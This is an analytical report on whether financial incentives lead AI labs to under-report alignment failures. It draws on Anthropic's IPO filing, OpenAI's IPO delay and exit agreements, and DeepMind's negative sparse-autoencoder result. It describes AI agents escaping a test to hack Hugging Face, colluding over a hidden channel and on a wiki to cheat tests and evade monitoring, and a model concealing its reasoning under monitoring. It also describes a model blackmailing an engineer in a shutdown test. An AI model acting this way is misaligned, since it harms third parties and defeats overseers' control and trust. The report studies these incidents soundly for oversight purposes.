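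A company that misses the target keeps the shares it would have sold to the investor, so it isn't $10 billion poorer. But it must find the money elsewhere, perhaps at a lower share price. If the target had no deadline, the company might reach it a quarter later. At a 10% annual cost of capital, that delay in receiving $10 billion would cost about $250 million. A funder that wants honest safety tests should therefore be wary of revenue targets with fixed dates.

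Lost revenue is more dangerous for a company with large fixed costs. *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) put Anthropic's computing commitments at $750 billion. Some agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand, and Anthropic warns that missing certain obligations could put it in default on others. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal about 11 years of revenue, although they are spread over many years and revenue has been growing quickly.

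A breach of contract can also make borrowing more expensive. Rijo describes $42 billion of financing in which Broadcom accepts notes from Anthropic in place of cash rent on Anthropic's chips. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the agreement calls a Breach Period. On $1 billion of notes, the higher rate would add $40 million of interest in the first year.

But Anthropic was in a much stronger position than a start-up about to run out of cash. Mowshowitz calculates that it had $131 billion on hand before the listing, and that its cash flow was positive in the first half of 2026. Losing one tranche might slow its expansion but would be unlikely to close the company. Its staff would therefore be less likely to hide a finding to secure any single milestone payment.

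After a listing, the share price may matter more. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Amazon held about 1.94 billion Anthropic shares after the offering, plus notes convertible into another 1.55 billion. At the listing price of $83, the combined stake was worth about $289 billion. A safety finding that lowered the share price by 10% would cost Amazon about $29 billion on paper, more than the $18 billion it had invested by mid-2026. Employees who own shares would also lose money. But Amazon could lose even more if Anthropic hid a danger and someone later exposed it, so its large stake gives it a reason to prefer silence only if the finding is likely to stay hidden.

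### What securities law requires

A listing also creates pressure to disclose bad news. A company that sells shares to the American public must publish a prospectus containing the facts and risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. If the prospectus is misleading or leaves out such a fact, investors who lose money can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them.

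Cape Fear Advisors counted 999 SEC filings from 1 January to 17 July 2026 that mentioned Anthropic, none of which Anthropic had written. On 26 October, Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which contained its prospectus. Mills counted about 69,800 words on risks, compared with 15,600 in Meta's listing documents.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that misaligned systems might "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Anthropic's models already write much of its code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to control it. A catastrophic incident might cause more damage than the whole insurance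 industry could cover.

Anthropic also said that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behavior. As a result, its ability to measure their alignment "may decline". This gives investors reason to be cautious about the other safety results too, because a reassuring result is weaker evidence if the model can hide what the test is looking for.

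Mills reports that the prospectus also describes how four Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One model found a password and used it to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed system settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight.

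### Why a warning is not a finding

The account of the four models describes things that happened, so other people can check it and ask what Anthropic did next. A statement that AI could cause a catastrophe is much harder to prove wrong. The team with the invented monitor could truthfully warn its funder that "our method may not work on future models", but that would tell the funder far less than the 58% detection rate would.

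Investors also learn little about a company's own test results from a general warning. A careful lawyer would include one whether the tests had gone well or badly, because it offers some protection if investors later sue. As in Dye's model, investors then can't distinguish companies with bad news from companies with none. The length of the risk section adds to the difficulty, since it would take more than four and a half hours to read at 250 words a minute.

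This difference has mattered in US courts. In 2021, an appeals court let shareholders proceed with a case alleging that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had relied on general warnings about data security after discovering a flaw that had exposed users' private data. By the same reasoning, an AI company could be in legal trouble if it warned investors that its models might one day deceive its testers when it already had important evidence that they did.

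The company still decides first which findings are important enough to disclose. Mills notes Anthropic's warning that its models' capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Investors can use that sentence to judge the company's general prospects, but they can't learn from it which measures have failed on which models. Securities law also doesn't require AI developers to run specific safety tests, so it can't compel disclosure of results from tests that nobody ran.

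Critics find the prospectus inadequate for different reasons. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objects to its tone because he thinks Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary technical problem, and plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. An investor who accepted that description might later object if the company gave up revenue to deal with a bad safety finding.

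*Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) objects that the prospectus covers harm to the public only as a possible cost to Anthropic. Chakravorti found one passing mention of people relying too much on AI and none of workers losing their skills. He proposes that Anthropic also publish a "Public Risk Statement" describing the harm to everyone else, who checks the AI's work, and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it.

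As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic does have a legal duty to consider those people. It must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of those its conduct affects and the long-term benefit of humanity. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can elect a majority of its board. The seven co-founders will initially control 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally, except the election of the trust's directors. These arrangements could help the company accept a loss for the sake of safety.

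But outsiders have little power to enforce the duty. Delaware law lets shareholders with a large enough stake sue over how directors balance these interests, but gives no such right to members of the public whom a model might harm. The law also requires the company to issue periodic statements on how it has served the people it affects. Chakravorti notes criticism that Anthropic's statements describe its efforts and not its results.

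Disclosure can itself carry legal risks. Chakravorti points out that Anthropic warned investors that its public statements about the dangers of AI "may be used against us in litigation". A company's lawyers therefore have reason to want broad warnings in the prospectus and fewer detailed statements elsewhere.

Anthropic listed successfully despite its warnings, selling its shares at $83 each, above its proposed range of $70 to $78. That price valued the company at about $1.10 trillion. This doesn't show that investors ignore safety findings, since they may already have known about the dangers or thought the expected profits were worth the risk. A new and specific finding might affect the price very differently.

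### OpenAI's postponed listing

In September 2026, OpenAI appeared to put safety ahead of money. Sam Altman told Fortune on 11 September that the company would not go public that year. He called it "an ill-advised moment" to do so because of "everything happening with safety" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He said OpenAI had work to do on safety and alignment and needed to be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". He was happy, he said, to do this work "as a private company" (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*).

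The concern arose from a series of incidents described by Ma, in which groups of AI agents had broken into websites, including that of the AI company Hugging Face, and communicated secretly with each other. That week, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI had also resigned and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly.

But OpenAI had been considering a delay before the September alarm. Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, writes that the 2027 date had surfaced in June, when reports said Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. Before that, OpenAI's chief financial officer had told staff that the company would list in 2027 or sooner. Stan counts three explanations for the date: valuation, readiness and safety. He adds that the existence of other explanations doesn't make the safety one untrue.

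Market conditions also favored waiting. Ma reports that a major consideration in June was the listing of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, whose shares had risen and then fallen sharply. Markets were still unsettled in September. An executive who cared only about the share price might therefore have made the same decision.

The delay may not have cost OpenAI much. It postponed one way of obtaining Amazon's $35 billion, but a listing in 2027 would still come well before the commitment expires. If OpenAI had to wait a year for the money and could otherwise have earned 5% on it, the delay would cost about $1.75 billion. The cost would be lower if OpenAI reached the undisclosed milestone before listing or Amazon chose to pay early. OpenAI also had other investors. The February funding round that included Amazon's commitment raised $110 billion in total, according to GeekWire.

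Anthropic, by contrast, publicly filed to list six weeks after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 12 September that AI companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models' capabilities. A company can sell shares and still slow its research. But Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic intends to give independent evaluators access to the company regardless of what its competitors do, and to slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

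Anthropic's dispute with the US government is clearer evidence that an AI company will sometimes put revenue at risk. According to Nolan, Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. However, the dispute was about how a customer could use the models, and Anthropic could defend its position in public. This is different from risking revenue by disclosing that its own model had failed a safety test.

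Staying private protects OpenAI from shareholders who might object to a costly safety decision, but it also means OpenAI doesn't yet have to publish a prospectus or the regular reports required of listed companies. Cape Fear Advisors notes that the public learned of OpenAI's audited 2025 results from the journalist Ed Zitron, whose reporting the Financial Times verified, not from a company filing. A private company can still face legal action for misleading its investors, as Theranos did, but outsiders have fewer official statements to check.

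## Do AI companies under-report alignment failures?

Nobody knows what share of their alignment failures AI companies report. To find out, researchers would need a list of failures that doesn't depend on what the companies publish, like the list of drug trials in the FDA's files. The closest thing is the Frontier Risk Report from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies in which AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) clearly acted against the intentions of their developers or users. METR can't know how many incidents it missed, so its count doesn't give a reporting rate.

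### What researchers have measured

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* compares 186 reports developers published when releasing models with 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely the work of outsiders. It covers seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental impact. Developers' reporting on bias and environmental impact was declining. Outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more widely and more rigorously. Only developers can report reliably on matters such as where their data came from, but they give these disclosures low priority unless disclosure helps win customers or satisfies a legal requirement.

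That is some evidence, from interviews with developers, that commercial motives affect what they report. But alignment failures were not among the seven topics. The researchers also left out joint evaluations with bodies such as AISI and METR, because those mostly covered other dangers, such as biological weapons.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published by five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. With the help of a language model, they identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities. That is about 15% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities', so the companies were not neglecting safety as a whole.

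Papers from AI companies increasingly focused on alignment and pre-release testing, while only academics still paid much attention to ethics and bias. Just 4% of company papers dealt with high-stakes topics such as persuasion, misinformation and medical use, or with business liabilities such as copyright. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies may avoid researching or publicising problems that could hurt sales or attract regulation.

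The academic figure for the same topics was 6%, so academics neglected them almost as much despite having no product to sell. Their reason may be different, since they lack data on how people use the models. The count also excludes system cards, where developers report many of their models' failures. The count can show that companies favor some topics over others, but not that they concealed problems they found.

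*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures openness more broadly, scoring 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers had revised the indicators and added companies, so part of the fall may reflect a harder test. Some indicators concern safety, but many concern training data, computing power and other matters that a company might keep from competitors. A low score therefore shows that a company is secretive, but not that it is hiding bad results.

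*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence of selective reporting. It examines Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

The best of many scores is likely to be inflated even if all the versions are equally good. If chance typically moves a score by 10 points in either direction, the best of 27 will on average be about 20 points too high. The site's operators disputed the study's account of their policies, and some of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised. The scores measure which answers people prefer and have little to do with safety, but a company could inflate a safety score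 in the same way, by testing many versions and publishing only the best result.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* examines safety reporting for models that anyone can download. Of the 500 most popular models on the hosting site Hugging Face in January 2026, 498 had a model card, a document describing the model, and 376 had fields about safety. But these fields often gave only a general warning, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", without explaining how the developer had tested it or which failures had occurred. Popular models were documented no more thoroughly than others. The amount of detail depended mainly on the developer, which suggests that company habits matter more than public attention.

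### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise the company and to keep the agreement itself secret. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned because he no longer trusted OpenAI to act responsibly, refused to sign even though he expected to lose equity that the New York Times valued at about $1.7 million.

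Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned equity and never would. He said he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that allowed OpenAI to take back earned equity. Within days, OpenAI removed the terms from its exit paperwork and released former employees from the promise, except where the company had made the same promise in return.

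The following month, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for better protection of people who raise concerns. They claimed that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). In July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had also discouraged staff from going to regulators. In October, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns.

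OpenAI's agreements are the clearest case of a frontier AI company making money conditional on silence. Under Levitt and Snyder's model, people should be paid for giving a warning, but these agreements threatened to take money from employees who gave one. However, the threat applied to criticism of any kind, and the public evidence doesn't identify a particular safety finding that it kept secret. The money was also the employees' own, not a tranche that OpenAI was waiting to receive.

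### What staff say about unpublished research

In December 2025, Wired reported claims by four unnamed people that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish work on how AI might harm the economy. At least two members of its economic research team had left, including Tom Cunningham, who told colleagues in a parting message that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocacy arm.

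OpenAI answered that it had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist in 2024. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research on them, because it was itself bringing AI into the world. Both sides could be right, because a company that waits for a solution before describing a problem will publish good news sooner than bad news, even if nobody means to hide anything.

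The complaint was about jobs, not alignment, but *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 online essay, gathers similar accounts from safety and policy staff. A former policy researcher at OpenAI said it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. Steven Adler, another former employee, had met resistance on several projects that drew attention to existential risk. Leo Gao, who still worked there, said OpenAI published most of its research on existential risk, but added that he might be unusually good at ignoring pressure.

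Researchers at Anthropic said they were generally free to publish and that their teams weighed a paper's usefulness against the work of writing it. The essay also cites a Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former DeepMind researchers said the company had become wary of publishing anything that made its Gemini models look less capable or less safe than their rivals.

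These accounts make it likely that frontier companies withhold some safety research. But they come from a handful of people who may not be typical, and the essay concedes that harmless explanations might account for most of the unpublished work.

### OpenAI and the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The following week, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were responsible. They had escaped from an internal test of their hacking skills and attacked the site to get the test's solutions. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented. It said its own security team had noticed the activity, though Hugging Face had already started to contain the attack when the two companies made contact.

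Hugging Face had already announced the break-in. OpenAI added the most damaging fact, which was whose models had done it, but it might have expected Hugging Face to find out anyway.

| Date in 2026 | Who made the disclosure | What they disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-July | Hugging Face | An AI agent had broken into its systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI | A model built for long tasks had failed in ways that pre-release tests missed |
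| 21 July | OpenAI | Its own models had attacked Hugging Face |
| 28 July | OpenAI | The models had also got into accounts on other services |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research | Detailed reports on the attack |
| Early September | Reuters and the Nightingale Collective | Agents believed to be OpenAI's had taken over a German wiki |
| 5 September | OpenAI | It had not publicly disclosed the wiki incident |
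| 16 September | OpenAI | Six more reports of unexpected or concerning behavior |

The first disclosure left much unexplained. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that executives at other AI companies were demanding more detail, and that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had avoided journalists' questions because the company was still investigating. OpenAI then promised a technical report and brought in the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research to examine how the models had behaved.

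METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) made the incident look considerably worse. OpenAI had described "a combination of OpenAI models" intent on solving a test. METR and Redwood found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel they weren't supposed to have, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents had also looked for ways to falsify records of their actions. They seemed mainly to want to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

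The five weeks between the two accounts don't show that OpenAI was hiding these facts. It had called its first findings preliminary, and it was still investigating while METR was. The three investigators originally had two days at OpenAI's offices. When they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total, and shared more records.

OpenAI controlled what the investigators could examine and publish. It limited the investigation to 26 June to 13 July, which excluded earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of its own infrastructure. It could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted it.

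Evaluators can have a reason to soften their criticism even when they have nothing to gain from a favorable result. METR took no payment, although it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. But it depends on good relationships with AI companies, and it acknowledged worrying that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders to investigate the next incident. These considerations affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though METR stood by its conclusions.

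### The incident that OpenAI did not disclose

The wiki incident is the strongest evidence that a frontier company knew about an alignment failure and didn't tell the public. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes how agents spent about two months sharing tips on a largely abandoned programming site to cheat on OpenAI's tests and avoid human monitoring. The Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, found more than 15,000 edits by agents, and about half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI.

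OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged it had not publicly disclosed the incident.

It is less clear when OpenAI found out. The site's moderators began deleting the agents' pages in June. The Nightingale Collective found that the agents stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI web addresses came to the site, and inferred that OpenAI had noticed the agents and shut them down. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any company lawyers had pressured employees. In its public response, it did not say what it had known or when.

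If those employees and the Nightingale Collective are right, some people at OpenAI knew about the wiki when the company updated its account of the Hugging Face attack on 28 July. OpenAI wrote in the update that it had not found other activity as severe or extensive as the attack, which it called a "platform-level compromise". It also wrote that the models had used "code paste websites" and other public services. OpenAI could have written both statements truthfully while knowing about the wiki, because anyone could edit the site and the agents didn't have to break in. But readers would not have learned that thousands of messages about cheating had been on a public website.

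OpenAI defended itself by saying that the incident was similar to other misaligned behavior it had already disclosed, and that the industry had no standard for which incidents to report. TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* takes the second point seriously, because messages on a dormant wiki don't fit neatly into the categories of incident that EU law requires companies to report. The European Commission received a report on the wiki from OpenAI but would not say when, so OpenAI may have told a regulator before it told the public.

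The lack of a reporting standard is a weaker excuse for silence when a company has been asked directly. Congressman Pat Ryan said that he and a colleague wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack to ask whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company refused to answer. Senator Richard Blumenthal sent further questions on 9 September in a letter that quotes an OpenAI employee telling Time that "related incidents have been happening for a while" (Blumenthal, 2026). The next day, Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that volunteers were also finding more sites that agents had used.

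On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which describes how it decides which misalignment to report. With it came six reports of behavior that the company had observed in the previous six months, so some of this information was probably weeks or months old when OpenAI released it. The framework is voluntary, and OpenAI still chooses which incidents meet its criteria.

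### The October 2026 dismissals

Two weeks later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly giving confidential information to an outside safety organisation. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team.

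According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak said OpenAI had told him verbally that it fired him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said the company had fired the three safety team members for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

Wang's account does not involve METR. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which summarises TechCrunch and CNBC coverage, reports that OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email as the reason for firing her. She said that OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting and ignored her request to remove it, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes.

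In a letter to OpenAI's safety committees on 8 October, the three denied leaking information about Astra, the company's newest model. They said the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and might become an excuse to give outside auditors less access. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to place outside auditors inside the company.

OpenAI said an investigation found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It described a pattern of misconduct that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator, and denied firing them for raising concerns. It also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations. But it didn't publicly identify the policies or the information involved, as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) noted.

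Outsiders cannot tell which of these accounts is right. The researchers may have broken a rule that OpenAI would have enforced against anyone, or OpenAI may have enforced its rules more strictly because of what they were studying. An independent review of the company's evidence could distinguish the two, but neither account has yet been independently reviewed.

The case doesn't show that OpenAI withheld a particular finding. METR had published its report about five weeks before news of the dismissals, and OpenAI had already disclosed the problem with Astra that most worried the researchers. The greater danger is to future findings, because employees who don't know which rule their colleagues broke may decide it is safest to say nothing to evaluators. OpenAI could check whether this has happened by letting an outside body survey its safety staff anonymously.

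### Failures that companies have reported voluntarily

Companies have also published findings that made their own products look bad. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days before it acknowledged the wiki incident. Its own tests had found that the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, revealed much less about possible misbehavior than in earlier models. Blumenthal adds that Astra showed signs of concealing its reasoning when it knew somebody was monitoring it. Companies rely on that reasoning to catch other failures, so OpenAI was admitting that one of its main safety methods had weakened.

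OpenAI had made a similar admission on 20 July, disclosing a negative safety finding about both a model and the tests used on it. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that the model, which was designed for long tasks, had failed in new ways during limited use by OpenAI's staff. The company's existing tests had not caught these failures, so it paused access to the model and developed new tests.

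Anthropic has made comparable disclosures. Its system card for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, described a test that gave the model invented information that engineers planned to replace it and that one of them was having an affair. The model tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs, even when its replacement shared its values. In July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced about a week apart that their models had escaped from tests and reached real computer systems. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added safeguards, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

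These reports rule out the simplest version of the suppression argument, that companies hide every alignment failure that might cost them money. They can't show what proportion of failures companies disclose. Companies also disclosed several of the reported failures while releasing the model concerned or after another organisation had announced the incident. A company had less to gain from silence if it had already decided to release the model or expected the news to come out.

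### Are alarming disclosures a form of advertising?

Some critics think companies publish frightening findings because these make their products sound powerful. A model that can break into a major website, for example, might also be useful to a customer who wants to defend one. Critics have made this charge since at least 2019, when OpenAI delayed releasing its full GPT-2 language model, saying people might misuse it.

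OpenAI's statement on the Hugging Face attack gives this view some support. It referred to the models' "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and encouraged security teams to apply for access to them. But any advertising value came with political and legal risk. Members of Congress asked hostile questions, and Blumenthal suggested that the break-ins could be a federal crime. TNW reports that 15 states demanded that evidence be kept, and that California's attorney general was reportedly investigating.

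If companies chose their disclosures for publicity, they would prefer failures that show off a model's abilities to failures that only show poor control. OpenAI's disclosures fit that prediction, since it reported the sophisticated attack on Hugging Face but not the agents sharing tips on a forgotten wiki. A simpler explanation also fits, which is that OpenAI disclosed the attack because Hugging Face had already announced it, and didn't disclose the wiki activity because nobody outside OpenAI had publicly linked the wiki to the company. The report that Astra was harder to monitor doesn't fit the publicity explanation, because it wouldn't make any customer want the model more.

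An accurate disclosure is useful to the public even if it also attracts customers. But the possibility of good publicity changes which findings companies are most tempted to hide. A company has less reason to suppress a demonstration of dangerous ability, because it may impress investors. Evidence that a safeguard has failed has no such benefit, so outside checks may be more necessary to make it public.

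### Rival explanations for silence

Legal caution may explain much of the silence. A company that announces that its agents used someone else's website without permission could help prosecutors or plaintiffs make a case against it. Legal caution is also hard to separate from financial motives, because a costly lawsuit can make investors more reluctant to fund the company.

OpenAI had good security reasons to withhold some details of a previously unknown flaw its models had found in another company's software, and the address of the wiki, whose pages contained hacking advice. But it could have disclosed that the wiki incident happened without giving the address.

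Competition affects what companies publish even about incidents they have admitted. METR gave OpenAI a private report with more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI let it publish only 30 of them verbatim, to protect intellectual property. A company may also keep a successful safety method secret to be known as the safest developer. *On closed-door AI safety research* cites interviews in which people at self-driving car companies described safety knowledge from crash data as a competitive advantage.

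Companies may also lack the staff to write up everything they find. METR had more than a thousand extremely long transcripts of the Hugging Face attack to analyse, and had to rely heavily on AI agents that often made mistakes. Such work could easily delay a full report by weeks. But a short notice that an incident has happened takes far less time to write, so a shortage of staff is a poor explanation for OpenAI's silence about the wiki.

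### Did a funding milestone cause any of these silences?

No public case links a withheld finding to a funding milestone. To establish one, somebody would have to show that people withheld a finding because they knew it threatened a payment.

The wiki incident comes closest to a case of a company suppressing a safety finding for financial reasons, because OpenAI has admitted that it didn't disclose the incident. Throughout the summer, Amazon had yet to make a conditional payment of $35 billion, and OpenAI was considering when to go public. News that its agents had been secretly coordinating could have made investors more cautious, so OpenAI had a financial reason not to disclose it.

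But it had the same reason in July, when it disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. By the time it published its six reports on 16 September, it had announced that it would not go public that year, which reduced the immediate pressure to please new investors. That timing is consistent with a financial motive, but equally consistent with a response to Reuters, the Nightingale Collective and angry politicians, who had all pressed the company in the preceding two weeks.

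Google DeepMind gets its money from its parent company, Alphabet, rather than from outside investors who pay in tranches. Its former researchers nevertheless describe it as reluctant to publish unflattering results about Gemini. If they are right, competition for customers can make a company reluctant to publish such results even without funding milestones. Removing milestones from OpenAI's or Anthropic's contracts might therefore make little difference to what they disclose.

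Internal records could settle what happened at OpenAI. In the Cruise case, investigators used the company's messages and notes to establish who knew about the dragging and when. If the states investigating the Hugging Face attack obtain similar records from OpenAI, they may be able to tell whether executives discussed the wiki and whether money was part of that discussion.

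## Do alignment researchers publish failed methods and null results?

Some do, but nobody has measured how many failures are missing. Alignment research has no equivalent of the TESS archive or the FDA's files.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) comes closest to measuring whether alignment researchers publish negative results. Navaie scored eight influential alignment papers against a set of research standards, and all eight scored zero for full reporting. That standard requires researchers to publish failures and null results alongside successes, disclose funding and conflicts of interest, and provide a public way to correct errors. In a separate pilot, only one of ten papers passed a test of complete reporting, although nine discussed their limitations substantively.

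Navaie chose the eight papers as illustrations, and one person did most of the scoring. A score of zero doesn't show that a team hid anything, since the team may have had no failures to report. A larger study of at least 30 papers is under way.

### Google DeepMind's report on sparse autoencoders

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and other interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind reported that a tool they had invested heavily in performed worse than a much simpler one.

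A language model turns text into long lists of numbers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few "latents" from a dictionary of many thousands. Researchers hoped that each latent would stand for one concept a person could recognise, such as a threat or a question mark. If so, they could inspect the latents to see, for example, whether a model was planning to deceive someone.

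Nobody has a list of the true concepts inside a language model, so the team couldn't check its SAEs against one. It reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious tasks, they should already be useful for something practical, so it tested them on detecting prompts in which a user asks for help with something harmful.

The competing method was a linear probe, which multiplies each of the model's internal numbers by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers set the weights using prompts they know to be harmful or harmless. The SAE detectors worked similarly but used only one or a few latents.

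The team trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts to Gemma 2, one of Google's openly available models. It then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources. Some used jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards) that had not appeared in training. Others only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

The SAE detectors did worse on these new prompts. Smith and colleagues had expected them to do better, because a detector built on a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in its training data. Each score in the table is the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

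| Detector | Prompts like those in training | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| One SAE latent | Much worse; could not fit even the training prompts | Worse, though the best came close in some cases |
| About 20 SAE latents | Nearly perfect | Worse than the linear probe |
| Linear probe using the SAE's reconstruction of the model's numbers | About 0.002 lower than the ordinary probe | 0.04 to 0.05 lower than the ordinary probe |

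The last row suggests that the SAEs were discarding some of the information the task required. The team suspected that the SAEs had been trained on too few real conversations, but training them further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The comparison was unfair to the SAEs in one respect, because they had helped the team clean the data used to train the linear probe. While inspecting the latents, the team noticed that one for question marks separated the two sets of training prompts well, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team then removed this and other accidental differences between the sets.

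One task can't settle whether a general-purpose tool is useful, and Smith and colleagues said the result alone would not have changed their plans. But other groups had similarly disappointing results at about the same time, and convincing successes were rare. The team therefore gave SAE research a lower priority, without abandoning it, and turned to comparing versions of a model, studying models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason at length. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists the SAE report among DeepMind's safety publications that year, alongside *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, so the failure did not end the company's work in the field.

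The team had less to lose than the six researchers with the invented monitor. It worked for a company with other sources of income, and no public evidence suggests that a payment depended on SAEs succeeding. The result also didn't make a Google product look unsafe, and it showed that linear probes, which need little compute, might catch harmful requests. The report is good evidence that a company will let its researchers publish a failed method, but weaker evidence about what happens when the failure would cost the team or company money.

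### Did other researchers agree?

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested SAE probes on many datasets and under difficult conditions, such as scarce data and wrong labels, and also found no consistent advantage over simpler methods. The two results are not fully independent, because two of the DeepMind researchers, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also worked on this paper.

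Kantamneni and colleagues nearly published a positive result. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they write that they "really wanted SAEs to win" and were repeatedly "tricked" by promising results that disappeared when they looked harder for a strong baseline. A team that needed a success by month twelve could have stopped at the first promising comparison and published a report in which every number was accurate.

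Later work found a more basic problem. An SAE can reproduce its input fairly well while missing most of the features researchers hope it will reveal. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tested four SAE designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of the designs found only 7–9% of those features, even though they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data.

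Smith and colleagues cite some contrary evidence from Anthropic, where SAEs had a slight advantage in detecting misuse of biology. The SAE detectors in that work could pick up signals from anywhere in a prompt, whereas the useful information in DeepMind's task was concentrated at the end. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a more flexible kind of probe could generally match this advantage.

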